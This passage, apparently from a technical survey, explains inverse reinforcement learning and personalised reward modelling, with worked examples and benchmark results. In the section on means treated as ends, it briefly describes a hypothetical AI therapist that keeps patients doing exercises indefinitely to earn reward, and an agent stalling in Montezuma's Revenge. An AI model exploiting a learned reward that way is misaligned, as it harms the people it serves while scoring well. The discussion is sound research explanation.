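Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this problem for several demonstrators who share a reward but differ in patience, which is represented by a discount factor. Doctors in intensive care, for example, may agree about what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Engineers often choose the discount factors first and then fit the reward. Yao and colleagues show that if the discount factors are wrong, one common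 method (maximum causal entropy IRL) finds either no reward that reproduces everyone's behaviour or exactly one, up to a constant, which may still be wrong. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, the behaviour narrowed down the possible discount factors, because only a small set of them allowed any reward to fit.

### Several environments and several horizons

Shortening Ben's delay worked because it changed the future and left his tastes alone. Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Take two decision problems with the same states, actions and reward, but with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition probabilities T₁ and T₂. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

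w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. An observer who knows the exact policies of two noisily optimal demonstrators in such a pair can recover their common reward up to a constant, if they have one. The condition works because each policy leaves its own v undetermined, but both must lead to the same reward. The equation lists the ways in which the two v's could change together without breaking that agreement.

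Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they write the two demonstrators' transition probabilities as matrices T₁ᵃ and T₂ᵃ. They then place I − γ₁T₁ᵃ beside I − γ₂T₂ᵃ, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where rank is the number of linearly independent columns. For three demonstrators, the corresponding matrix needs rank 3n − 1.

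The condition is simpler when two demonstrators act in the same environment and differ only in their known discount factors. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of the first and stacks the differences into one matrix. This matrix must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. Consider two rooms and two actions, staying and changing rooms. The difference between the two transition matrices has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required for two states.

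Adding a variable for whether the street outside is noisy, which nobody in the house can influence, gives four states. The condition then requires rank 3, but the differences have rank 2 at most. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even in different environments. In this example, a bonus of 5 for every quiet step adds the same expected amount to all policies, so it cannot affect anyone's choice. Whether Ana minds the noise matters only once the robot learns to close the window, but the robot cannot infer it from her past behaviour.

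Features can make the reward identifiable by ruling out such rewards in advance. If the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues add the features to the matrix for two demonstrators. They require rank 2n + d − 1 when some weighting of the features gives a constant reward. When none does, a rank of 2n + d suffices and identifies even the constant. The designer of Ana's four-feature reward for carrying coffee left out street noise, so the observer doesn't have to work out whether she minds it.

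For individual tastes, the most restrictive condition in these theorems is that the reward must be shared. Ben cannot serve as Ana's second demonstrator, because the robot is still trying to find out whether he has the same tastes. So Ana has to act in both environments herself, and her tastes must stay the same in between.

As a deadline approaches, one person's choices can cover different horizons. The last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final outcome, while earlier choices also depend on what is still to come. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward does not change over time and that the observer knows the value of each final state. Observing one person up to a deadline T steps away then identifies the reward up to a constant if two conditions hold. First, each state must be reachable with positive probability in exactly T − 1 steps. Second, the possible action sequences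 must yield n linearly independent patterns of discounted time spent in the n states. If the first condition holds but the second fails, the reward is not identifiable.

According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), researchers need only a small number of environments to infer a person's reward if they can build any environment they like. If their choice is restricted, picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best result possible with the same number. The robot described earlier, which changes the layout of a scene before asking about routes, applies much the same idea.

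All these results assume exact policies, but ten demonstrations give rough estimates at best. Cao and colleagues warn that two environments may satisfy the condition so narrowly that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Two nearly identical kitchens would be an example.

### Preferences and irrationality

Every theorem so far assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R). For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. Here are five explanations of how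 Ana carries her mug.

| Ana's reward | Ana's planner |
|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop counts four times as much as distance from herself | Does fairly well, with some human errors |
| Zero everywhere | Produces these movements whatever the reward |
| 1 for each movement she actually makes, 0 for all others | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each movement she actually makes, 0 for all others | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
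| The first reward with every sign reversed | The first planner, applied to the reversed reward |

The last row describes a woman who wants coffee on her laptop and consistently fails to put it there. All five rows predict the same movements in every kitchen, so observing her in new environments can't show which row is correct.

One way to try to rule out the odd explanations is to show that they are too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. Their argument has four steps.

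1. Every planner–reward pair contains the policy, since a short program can apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. The second, third and fourth rows need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. The fifth row differs from the first by two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.
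4. The first row is probably more complex than the middle three, because it must record how large each of Ana's biases is.

They illustrate the fourth step with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This step is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Still, a preference for simple explanations gives no reason to choose the first row over the fifth, even though a robot that acted on the fifth would pour coffee on the laptop.

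Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't come from observation. They hope that a few minimal ones will be enough when combined with enough data. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

In a comment on the online essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac argues that a proof about arbitrary programs does not apply to people, who are physical beings with much in common. Veedrac says we know that some mental states are good and others bad, so there must be something objective to learn. Similarly, temperature is objective even though we can choose a scale that rises or falls with heat. The essay's author replies that the sensible reading of people's preferences comes easily to us because we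 evolved machinery for empathy. An AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still have no reason to see their preferences as we do.

Both sides expect that identifying a person's reward will take knowledge about human beings, but they disagree about whether an outsider could discover that knowledge. A designer can build it in as assumptions without settling the question. Neither side offers an experiment, but the table above shows how far modest assumptions go. The first assumption is that people do better than chance by their own standards. This excludes the last two rows, and the usual choice model already includes this assumption by requiring β to be positive. (Reversing the signs of β and of all the weights gives the same probabilities.) The second is that everyone has roughly the same planner. This excludes the second row, since a planner that ignores the reward would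 make Ana and Ben behave alike. The third is that the reward depends on a few features of the scene, which excludes the third row and leaves only the sensible explanation.

The same assumptions fail on a more ordinary problem. Suppose Ana misjudges depth and always holds the mug ten centimetres closer to the laptop than she means to. She chooses better than chance, her planner is otherwise normal, and her reward has few features. The fitted reward will still imply that she is content with less clearance. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that a method that assumes random mistakes gives wrong results when a person repeats the same kind of mistake. So modest assumptions seem enough to rule out absurd accounts of a person, but not to distinguish a preference from a consistent error.

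Asking Ana directly would help. If she says she wants half a metre but keeps leaving 40 centimetres, the robot has a reason to suspect an error. Trusting her answer over her movements is a further normative assumption, though a plausible one here. That assumption is less safe for vaguer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values depend on the order in which questions are asked.

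### Beliefs that look like tastes

People also act on what they believe, and a false belief can look like an unusual taste. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, work out the proposal, mentioned earlier, of adding expected future rewards to the score of a clip. The bootstrapped return of a clip that ends in state s_T is

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T),

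where V(s_T) is what the person expects to follow. V need not be accurate.

Suppose a robot should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In clip A, it takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure, which is then three steps away. One person thinks the edge is a dead end and might expect ten more steps from there, so they score A at −11 and B at −5. Another believes the robot can leave at the left and reappear next to the treasure, so they expect one more step and score A at −2. The first person prefers B and the second prefers A, although both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. A method that adds up only the rewards within each clip would have to explain their choices by giving them different reward functions.

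Marklund and Van Roy prove that the two can be separated under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them. The second is that the person compares clips as if each would continue according to one fixed idea of how the agent will act and how the world works. This idea may be wrong, but under it the starting state must not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. By the alignment theorem, some pair of r and V then reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and in every such pair r ranks the endless futures as the person does.

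This is consistent with the result of Cao and colleagues, because people's comparisons between clips reveal more about their reward than their policy does. The two clips can start in different states, whereas a person at home can only choose what to do from their current state.

It takes a lot of questions, however. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each person to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants in the previous section's human studies answered six or ten questions per task. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V is then equal on both sides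 and cancels out. A robot learning Ana's taste in routes should therefore show her routes with the same destination.

### Means that look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. A reward function that gives vegetables a high score in both cases wrongly treats them as an end in the second, where they are only a means to health.

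They define this confusion as a mixture. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree m, where 0 < m ≤ 1, if after rescaling and the addition of a constant it equals

(1 − m) · r + m · V*.

V*(s) measures how good it is to be in state s if the agent follows the best policy from then on. Even a small m can be disastrous, as in this example with three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. It can try to reach an intermediate state with reward −1, but each attempt succeeds only with probability ε. The intermediate state leads to a goal with reward M, and the goal leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common or the intermediate state indefinitely.

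If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step and spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Suppose the learned reward is right about the goal and the common state but gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 per step under the person's actual reward, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every degree of conflation above zero if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

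They also show how the standard method produces the confusion. Suppose people take the future into account when they compare moves, but the method assumes they don't. Suppose also that they compare single moves from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals V plus a constant, which measures only how promising each state is. If people compare longer clips instead, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

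The example is sensitive because the agent can rarely revisit the rewarding state and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is promising but unpleasant. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often start by resisting a compulsion for one minute, then build up to longer periods. A cured patient leaves, but one who keeps doing one-minute exercises earns the therapist a reward every time. This case is hypothetical, but the agent that stalled at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge showed the same pattern. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

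### Reading a personality from fitted weights

An observer can infer caution from a high weight on distance from hot coffee, or impatience from a low discount factor, only after excluding other explanations. Suppose Ben, Eva and Farid all keep the mug a metre away. Ben dislikes having hot liquid near him, Eva believes the lid leaks, and Farid needs a clean shirt for a meeting in an hour. The same weight fits all three, but it reflects a lasting taste only in Ben's case.

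A robot could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. Eva should let the mug come closer once the robot shows her that the lid is tight, and Farid should relax after his meeting. Ben should behave as before, and only if he does would it be reasonable to call him cautious about hot drinks. Calling him a cautious person in general would require evidence from situations that don't involve coffee.

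Observers have the same difficulty inferring an agent's personality from its behaviour. The fearful robot and the incurious robot described earlier both ignored a noise in the next room, and observers could tell them apart only by offering each something new and harmless. Engineers can test an agent in as many environments as they like, but they can't do the same with Ben.

When no such test is possible, an observer can still report what all the rewards that fit the behaviour have in common. Ben's choice between the two coffees doesn't show how patient he is or how much he likes a large coffee. But every explanation in which he chooses well implies that a large coffee in three steps is worth less to him than a small one now. A robot can safely use that fact as long as the coffee machine takes three steps.

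## How does data from many people help to learn one person's reward?

Ben will not sit through hundreds of tests, but the company that sells his robot may have data from thousands of other kitchens. The robot can use those data as a prior, so that before Ben makes any choices, it treats common rewards as more likely than rare ones. How much this helps to infer Ben's reward depends on how people resemble one another, and each method below makes a different assumption about that.

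### Between one model per person and one for all

A chatbot developer could train a separate reward model for every user, but few users give enough feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people compared chatbots' answers. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit so few choices perfectly and still predict the next one badly. A pooled reward model has plenty of data but gives the same answer the same score for Ana and Ben.

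A model that ignores individual differences can predict a person's choices better than a poor personalised model. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a few personal weights separately for each PRISM user, on top of reward functions that all users shared. These personalised models predicted 63.1% of held-out choices, while a model fitted to everyone's pooled data predicted 64.4%.

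Statisticians have a standard compromise between the two. Suppose users' weights on distance from the laptop average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ana's first few choices suggest a weight of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

(0.5/0.2² + 0.8/0.3²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.3²) = 0.59.

With ten times as many choices, the estimate moves to 0.74. Other people's data therefore matter most at the start, and Ana's own choices matter more as she makes more of them. The calculation assumes that everyone varies around one average, so it describes people poorly if they fall into distinct groups.

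### Groups of similar people

Suppose instead that people fall into a few groups, and that everyone in a group has the same reward. The robot must estimate both who belongs to each group and what each group's reward is. It alternates between fitting a reward to each group's demonstrations and using those rewards to re-estimate who belongs to which group. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation.

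The expectation step computes the probability that person i belongs to group j:

qᵢⱼ = sⱼ P(Dᵢ | wⱼ) / Σₖ sₖ P(Dᵢ | wₖ)

Here Dᵢ is person i's behaviour, wⱼ contains group j's reward weights, and sⱼ is group j's share of the population. The maximisation step refits each group's weights, counting person i's behaviour in proportion to qᵢⱼ, and sets each sⱼ to the average of qᵢⱼ over all people.

Suppose three people each carry the mug four times. The program starts with two groups of equal size, one with Ana's weights and one with Ben's. With β = 1, Ana's weights predict that a person takes route B 68% of the time, and Ben's predict 36%.

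| Trips by route B | Probability of the first group, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 93% | Over 99% |
| 3 of 4 | 77% | 95% |
| 0 of 4 | 6% | Under 1% |

Between the two rounds, the program refits each group to the people assigned to it. The predicted chance of taking route B is then 86% in the first group and 20% in the second. The person who took route B on three trips out of four now looks much more like a member of the first group, although they haven't done anything new.

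Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combine this loop with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They credit the basic version, which requires the number of groups in advance, to Babes and colleagues (2011). Their program assigns each demonstration, rather than each person, to a group, so it can also handle somebody who behaves differently from one day to the next. They add that separate groups may indicate a missing feature. For example, if Ana's trips split into two groups, the robot may not have recorded whether the cup had a lid.

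When nobody knows the number of groups, the program can infer it with a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. The name compares demonstrations to customers who join a table in proportion to how many people already sit there, or occasionally start a new one. With n demonstrations so far, the prior probabilities are

existing group: (size of the group) / (n + α), new group: α / (n + α).

If nine demonstrations form groups of six and three, and α = 1, the next demonstration joins the larger group with probability 60%, joins the smaller with probability 30%, and starts a new group with probability 10%. The program then multiplies these probabilities by how well each group's reward explains the demonstration. In the worst case, nearly every demonstration ends up in its own group, and fitting a reward to each group takes a lot of computation. Rajasekaran and colleagues therefore take only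 one small step towards each group's reward per round, and use random resampling to remove improbable groups. They prove that the procedure settles on a grouping, though possibly not the best one. They tested it in a grid world and on simulated robot cars.

There is little evidence that grouping helps with real people's tastes. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 raters of Reddit post summaries into two groups. The groups' reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three results are close to guessing. The researchers call the work preliminary and report no repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

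### A shared task and a personal style

People who do the same job in different ways still have the job in common. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, built this into the reward:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ R̃ᵢ

R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is a reward for strategy i, and αᵢ is its importance. A separate neural network computes each part. Training uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a program practises the task while the reward networks learn to score the human demonstrations above the program's attempts. A penalty, αᵢ times the average size of R̃ᵢ, keeps the strategy rewards small.

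The penalty moves whatever people have in common into the shared task reward. Suppose two table-tennis players have total rewards of 5 and 7 for the same stroke. The networks could split these totals into a task reward of 0 and personal rewards of 5 and 7, or a task reward of 6 and personal rewards of −1 and 1. The absolute values of the personal rewards add up to 12 in the first split and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the second split.

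Chen and colleagues could check the learned rewards in simulation because they knew the true ones. They used 20 strategies for balancing a pole on a cart, such as leaning it to the left, and two strategies for moving a one-legged robot, hopping and crawling. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. For the strategy rewards, the baseline is AIRL trained separately on each strategy.

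| Reward | Shared task plus style | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pole (average) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The data from other strategies thus helped to identify each strategy as well as the common task. Ten students then guided a real robot arm through three table-tennis strokes, and after training the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it. But the researchers had told the students which stroke to play and given the program the labels, so the styles did not belong to particular people.

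The method assumes that everyone puts the task first. It also treats any preference that all the demonstrators share as part of the task. If all 20 strategies had leaned the pole to the left, the method would have counted leaning left as part of the task.

### Learned features and personal weights

Ana's coffee reward already has a shared part and a personal part, since everyone uses the same features and only the weights are hers. Factorised reward models keep this form but learn the features as well:

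rᵤ(x) = wᵤ · φ(x)

Here x is a prompt with a response, φ is a network that turns it into a short list of numbers, and wᵤ holds user u's weight for each number. The program fits φ and all users' weights together so that the choice model predicts everyone's choices. For a new user, it keeps φ fixed and estimates only the weights. Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, applied this approach to language models.

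Suppose training produces two features that roughly measure brevity and warmth. A short answer scores 2.0 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth, and a friendly one scores 0.5 and 1.5.

| User | Weights (brevity, warmth) | Short answer | Friendly answer | Picks the short one (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 73% |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Carla | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |

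The developer needs to learn only two numbers about each user, and data from all three users helps to train the features. The features' names are only an interpretation. Doubling the brevity feature and halving everyone's weight on it would leave all the scores unchanged, and so would many ways of mixing the two features into new ones, if the weights were adjusted to match. Grouping is a special case in which each feature is one group's whole reward and each user has a weight of 1 on a single feature and 0 on the others.

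Lee and colleagues object that earlier methods estimate each user's weights separately, as single numbers with no indication of how reliable they are. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), represents a user as a bell curve in a shared space of preferences. A small network converts each of the user's comparisons into a curve, and VRF combines these curves by averaging their means, weighting each mean by one over its curve's variance. For example, a curve with mean 1 and variance 1 and another with mean 4 and variance 4 combine into a curve with mean 1.6 and variance 0.8. Each feature also has a curve in this space, and the closer it is to the user's curve, the larger the user's weight on that feature. The weights are never negative and sum to one.

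During training, VRF also discounts predictions about which the features disagree:

P = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Here m is the average difference between the two responses over all features, using the user's weights, and s² is the variance around that average. For Ana, the short answer is ahead by 1.5 on brevity and behind by 1.0 on warmth, so m = 1.0 and s² = 1.0. The predicted probability that she picks it drops from 73% to 70%.

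But features can disagree even when a person's preference is well known. If Ana has a settled preference for brevity with a little warmth, the formula would still discount it after a thousand consistent choices.

The table shows the percentage of choices these methods predicted correctly on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, when those users' tastes were most diverse.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
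|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

PReF beat the pooled model for users it had trained on but did much worse for new ones, which is consistent with overfitting. VRF did well for both. However, each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a combination of existing reward models, so these users satisfy the assumption behind factorisation by construction. For the real people in PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly and the pooled model 60.1%. VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies, with an average gap of about 3 percentage points, compared with 8 for the pooled model.

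Speed may be a more practical advantage. Once the language model has processed a new user's comparisons, VRF estimates the user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, because it only runs the small network. The methods that fit weights step by step take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### Latent codes

In a factorised model, a user's numbers multiply the features directly. A latent code z is a list of numbers that goes into the reward network along with the response x, giving r(x, z), so the network can use the code in any way that helps to predict choices. For example, a taste for jokes might affect the reward only in casual conversations.

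Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution q(z) over codes. The reward network then scores responses with codes drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

average log P(choices | z) − λ · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z) is a fixed prior and KL measures how far q is from it. The penalty stops the encoder from giving everyone a precise code that merely memorises their choices. A new user needs no further training, since the encoder can produce a code from their first comparisons.

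The same penalty can also prevent the model from learning individual differences. If each user supplies little data, training may minimize the loss by having the encoder give everyone the same distribution and the reward network ignore the code. This leaves a pooled model with unnecessary parts, a failure that Lee and colleagues call posterior collapse. In their test on PRISM, VPL did slightly worse than the pooled model (59.2% against 60.1%). Cai and colleagues found the two practically equal on the same data, at 64.3% and 64.4%. Although both groups were testing VPL as a rival to their own methods, neither result gives much reason to think that it learned individual tastes.

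### A starting point that adapts quickly

Cai and colleagues use the factorised form but change what they learn from other people. Their method, meta reward modelling, looks for starting weights from which a few choices are enough to reach any particular user's weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a user from the training data and give them the common starting weights w₀.
2. Adjust the weights by one step to fit 10% of the user's choices.
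3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the other 90%.
4. Change w₀ and the features so that the same single step would have worked better.

For a new user, the program adjusts the starting weights and then uses the resulting reward. Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and a new user picks the friendly answer over the short one. The starting weights gave that choice a probability of 44%. With a step size of 0.5, one step changes the weights to 0.08 for brevity and 0.78 for warmth, and the probability rises to 66%. The average of everyone's weights isn't necessarily the starting point from which one step helps most.

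The method also gives more weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L in step 3 by sigmoid((L − τ)/0.5), where the threshold τ separates the harder half of the users from the easier half. If τ is 0.6, a loss of 0.9 is multiplied by 0.65 and a loss of 0.3 by 0.35. This helps people with unusual but consistent tastes, but it also gives more influence to people who answered carelessly, because both groups can have a high loss.

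Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users and on 40 people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half of the people in each set and treated the other half as new. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over both halves. All methods used the same underlying language-model representation.

| Method | PRISM | Summaries, 100 choices per training user | Summaries, 150 choices |
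|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |

The researchers' method reached 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% and 69.7% on the summaries with a newer representation, but they did not use that representation with the other methods in the table. In a fair comparison on PRISM, their method gains half a percentage point.

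It is unclear how much of that gain comes from personalisation. With one feature, every user gets the same ranking of responses, because a user's positive weight only scales the scores. Yet adding a second feature improved results only slightly, and adding more improved them hardly any further.

The method's accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance could explain most of this low result. If the method had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and was tested on ten choices from each, its accuracy for the tenth of users with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. Removing the extra emphasis on difficult users lowered the 37.9% figure by less than one point.

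### Do models use the choices they receive?

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in its prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and train it to predict the user's next choice. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, checked whether such models use the labels. They swapped the two labels in the past comparisons so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

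On one dataset, adding the comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, so the models had not simply ignored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models recognised users by other clues, such as the questions they had asked. Such clues help on the training data but do little to predict which answer a user will like next.

Their remedy is preference-aligned test-time training, which writes each comparison into a copy of some of the model's own parameters. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal activity after it has processed the chosen and the rejected response. The program updates a matrix W by

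W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η is the size of the step and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes the reward. Ignoring effects on other layers, a new response with activity k then gains

c · Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k,

where c is a constant and the sum covers all of the user's comparisons. A response gains if it resembles what the user chose more than what they rejected. With k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1) and k = (0.8, 0.3), the gain is 0.5c. If somebody swaps the labels, it becomes −0.5c. In the same label test, 78% of the correct predictions changed.

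The update takes one pass through the model, without a search for the best parameters. Scoring was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as when the comparisons were in the prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as when the model was trained on each user's data in the ordinary way.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with eight others on three datasets, PersonalLLM, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. The last two contain artificial users who judge answers by different standards of quality. These are the percentages of correct predictions for some of the methods with the smaller of two language models.

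| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The advantage is large, but all of these users are constructed or simulated. On two of the datasets, the pooled model did no better than guessing, so the users' test choices had almost nothing in common. Real people agree much more, as the pooled model's 64% on PRISM shows, so a personal method has less to add. The PersonalLLM scores also cannot be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, because their pooled model reached about 90% under the same benchmark name.

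### Profiles and histories for agents

An agent that plans trips or manages a calendar takes many steps before the user sees a result. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a day in Tokyo, which one user would like to spend in museums and another at anime-related places. Asking a user to compare complete plans is slow, so the paper's framework uses profiles and past behaviour instead.

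In the reward model, one network combines several written descriptions of the user into a single list of numbers. A second network uses a graph that links users to the items they have chosen. It repeatedly averages each user's numbers with those of nearby items and users, so people who chose the same things end up with similar numbers. An action's personal score is the dot product of the user's numbers and the action's, and the system combines this score with a language model's judgement.

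People also choose things for their popularity, and such choices reveal less about their own tastes. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the user's numbers into an interest part and a conformity part. The interest part should learn mainly from less popular items, and the conformity part from popular ones. But in the formula as printed, an item's popularity only adds a constant to the loss, which has no effect on training. It is therefore unclear what would separate the two parts beyond a penalty on overlap, and the researchers say that this penalty doesn't prove a true separation.

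A further problem is that some users score everything higher than others. Suppose a generous user's results average 8 and a strict user's average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A plan that scores 7 for the generous user is below their normal level, and one that scores 5 for the strict user is above it. Training against the pooled average of 6 would reinforce the wrong plan in both cases. The framework keeps a running average and variance for each user, called an anchor, and uses

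personal advantage = (score − baseline) / (the user's standard deviation).

The baseline is the average score of the agent's current attempts or a level somewhat below the user's historical average, whichever is higher. The plans in the example then get −1 and +1. Training adds this number to a separate one for general quality, so a plan that suits the user's taste can still lose if it is badly made.

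The system also stores successful procedures in a graph of users, tools and situations. For a new request, it retrieves similar procedures and other procedures from the same users, and puts the best matches in the agent's prompt.

On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, the smaller version of the agent scored 4.23 out of 5 for personalisation, against 4.03 for the strongest rival trained from the same language model. The table shows this score with one part removed at a time.

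| Version | Personalisation score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.23 |
| Without the learned preference model | 4.00 |
| Without user anchors | 3.90 |
| Without the interest part | 3.85 |
| Without the personal reward | 3.75 |
| Without the conformity part | 3.72 |
| Without the memory | 3.66 |

Removing the memory hurt performance the most, so the agent gets much of its personalisation from its prompt. Removing half of the preference model hurt performance more than removing all of it, which is hard to explain if each half contributes useful information about the user.

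In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, fifteen experts preferred this agent's answers to those of three others, especially for their relevance to the user. But the experts were judging on behalf of the users described in the benchmark rather than for themselves.

### A user unlike anyone in the data

Gita likes long, impersonal answers, and nobody in the training data does. Her favourite answer scores 0.5 for both brevity and warmth. The short answer described earlier is briefer and just as warm, and the friendly answer is warmer and just as brief, so weights that are zero or positive can't put her favourite first. Her true weights might be −0.5 and −0.5, which give her favourite a reward of −0.5, the friendly answer −1.0 and the short one −1.25.

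| Assumption | What happens to Gita |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of groups | She gets the reward of whichever group fits her least badly |
| An unknown number of groups | She may get a group of her own, with only her own data to train it |
| Shared task, personal style | Her style reward has to outweigh any warmth that the task reward includes, and the penalty keeps it small |
| Weights that are positive and sum to one, as in VRF | She becomes a mixture of other people's tastes, none of which is hers |
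| Weights of either sign | The model can represent her, if she makes enough choices |
| Latent code | The encoder has to guess a code for comparisons unlike those it trained on, and may give her a familiar one |
| A learned starting point | The weights can become negative, but a few steps from a typical user's position may not take them far enough |
| Test-time training | Her choices push the scores in the right direction, but must first overcome the model's general liking for warmth |
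| Profiles and histories | She gets the tastes of people who resemble her on paper or who bought the same things |

The model at least has the features Gita cares about. If she disliked metaphors and no feature measured them, no choice of weights could capture her dislike. The network learns a feature only if it helps to predict the training users' choices, so the model will usually lack a feature for a taste that hardly anyone has.

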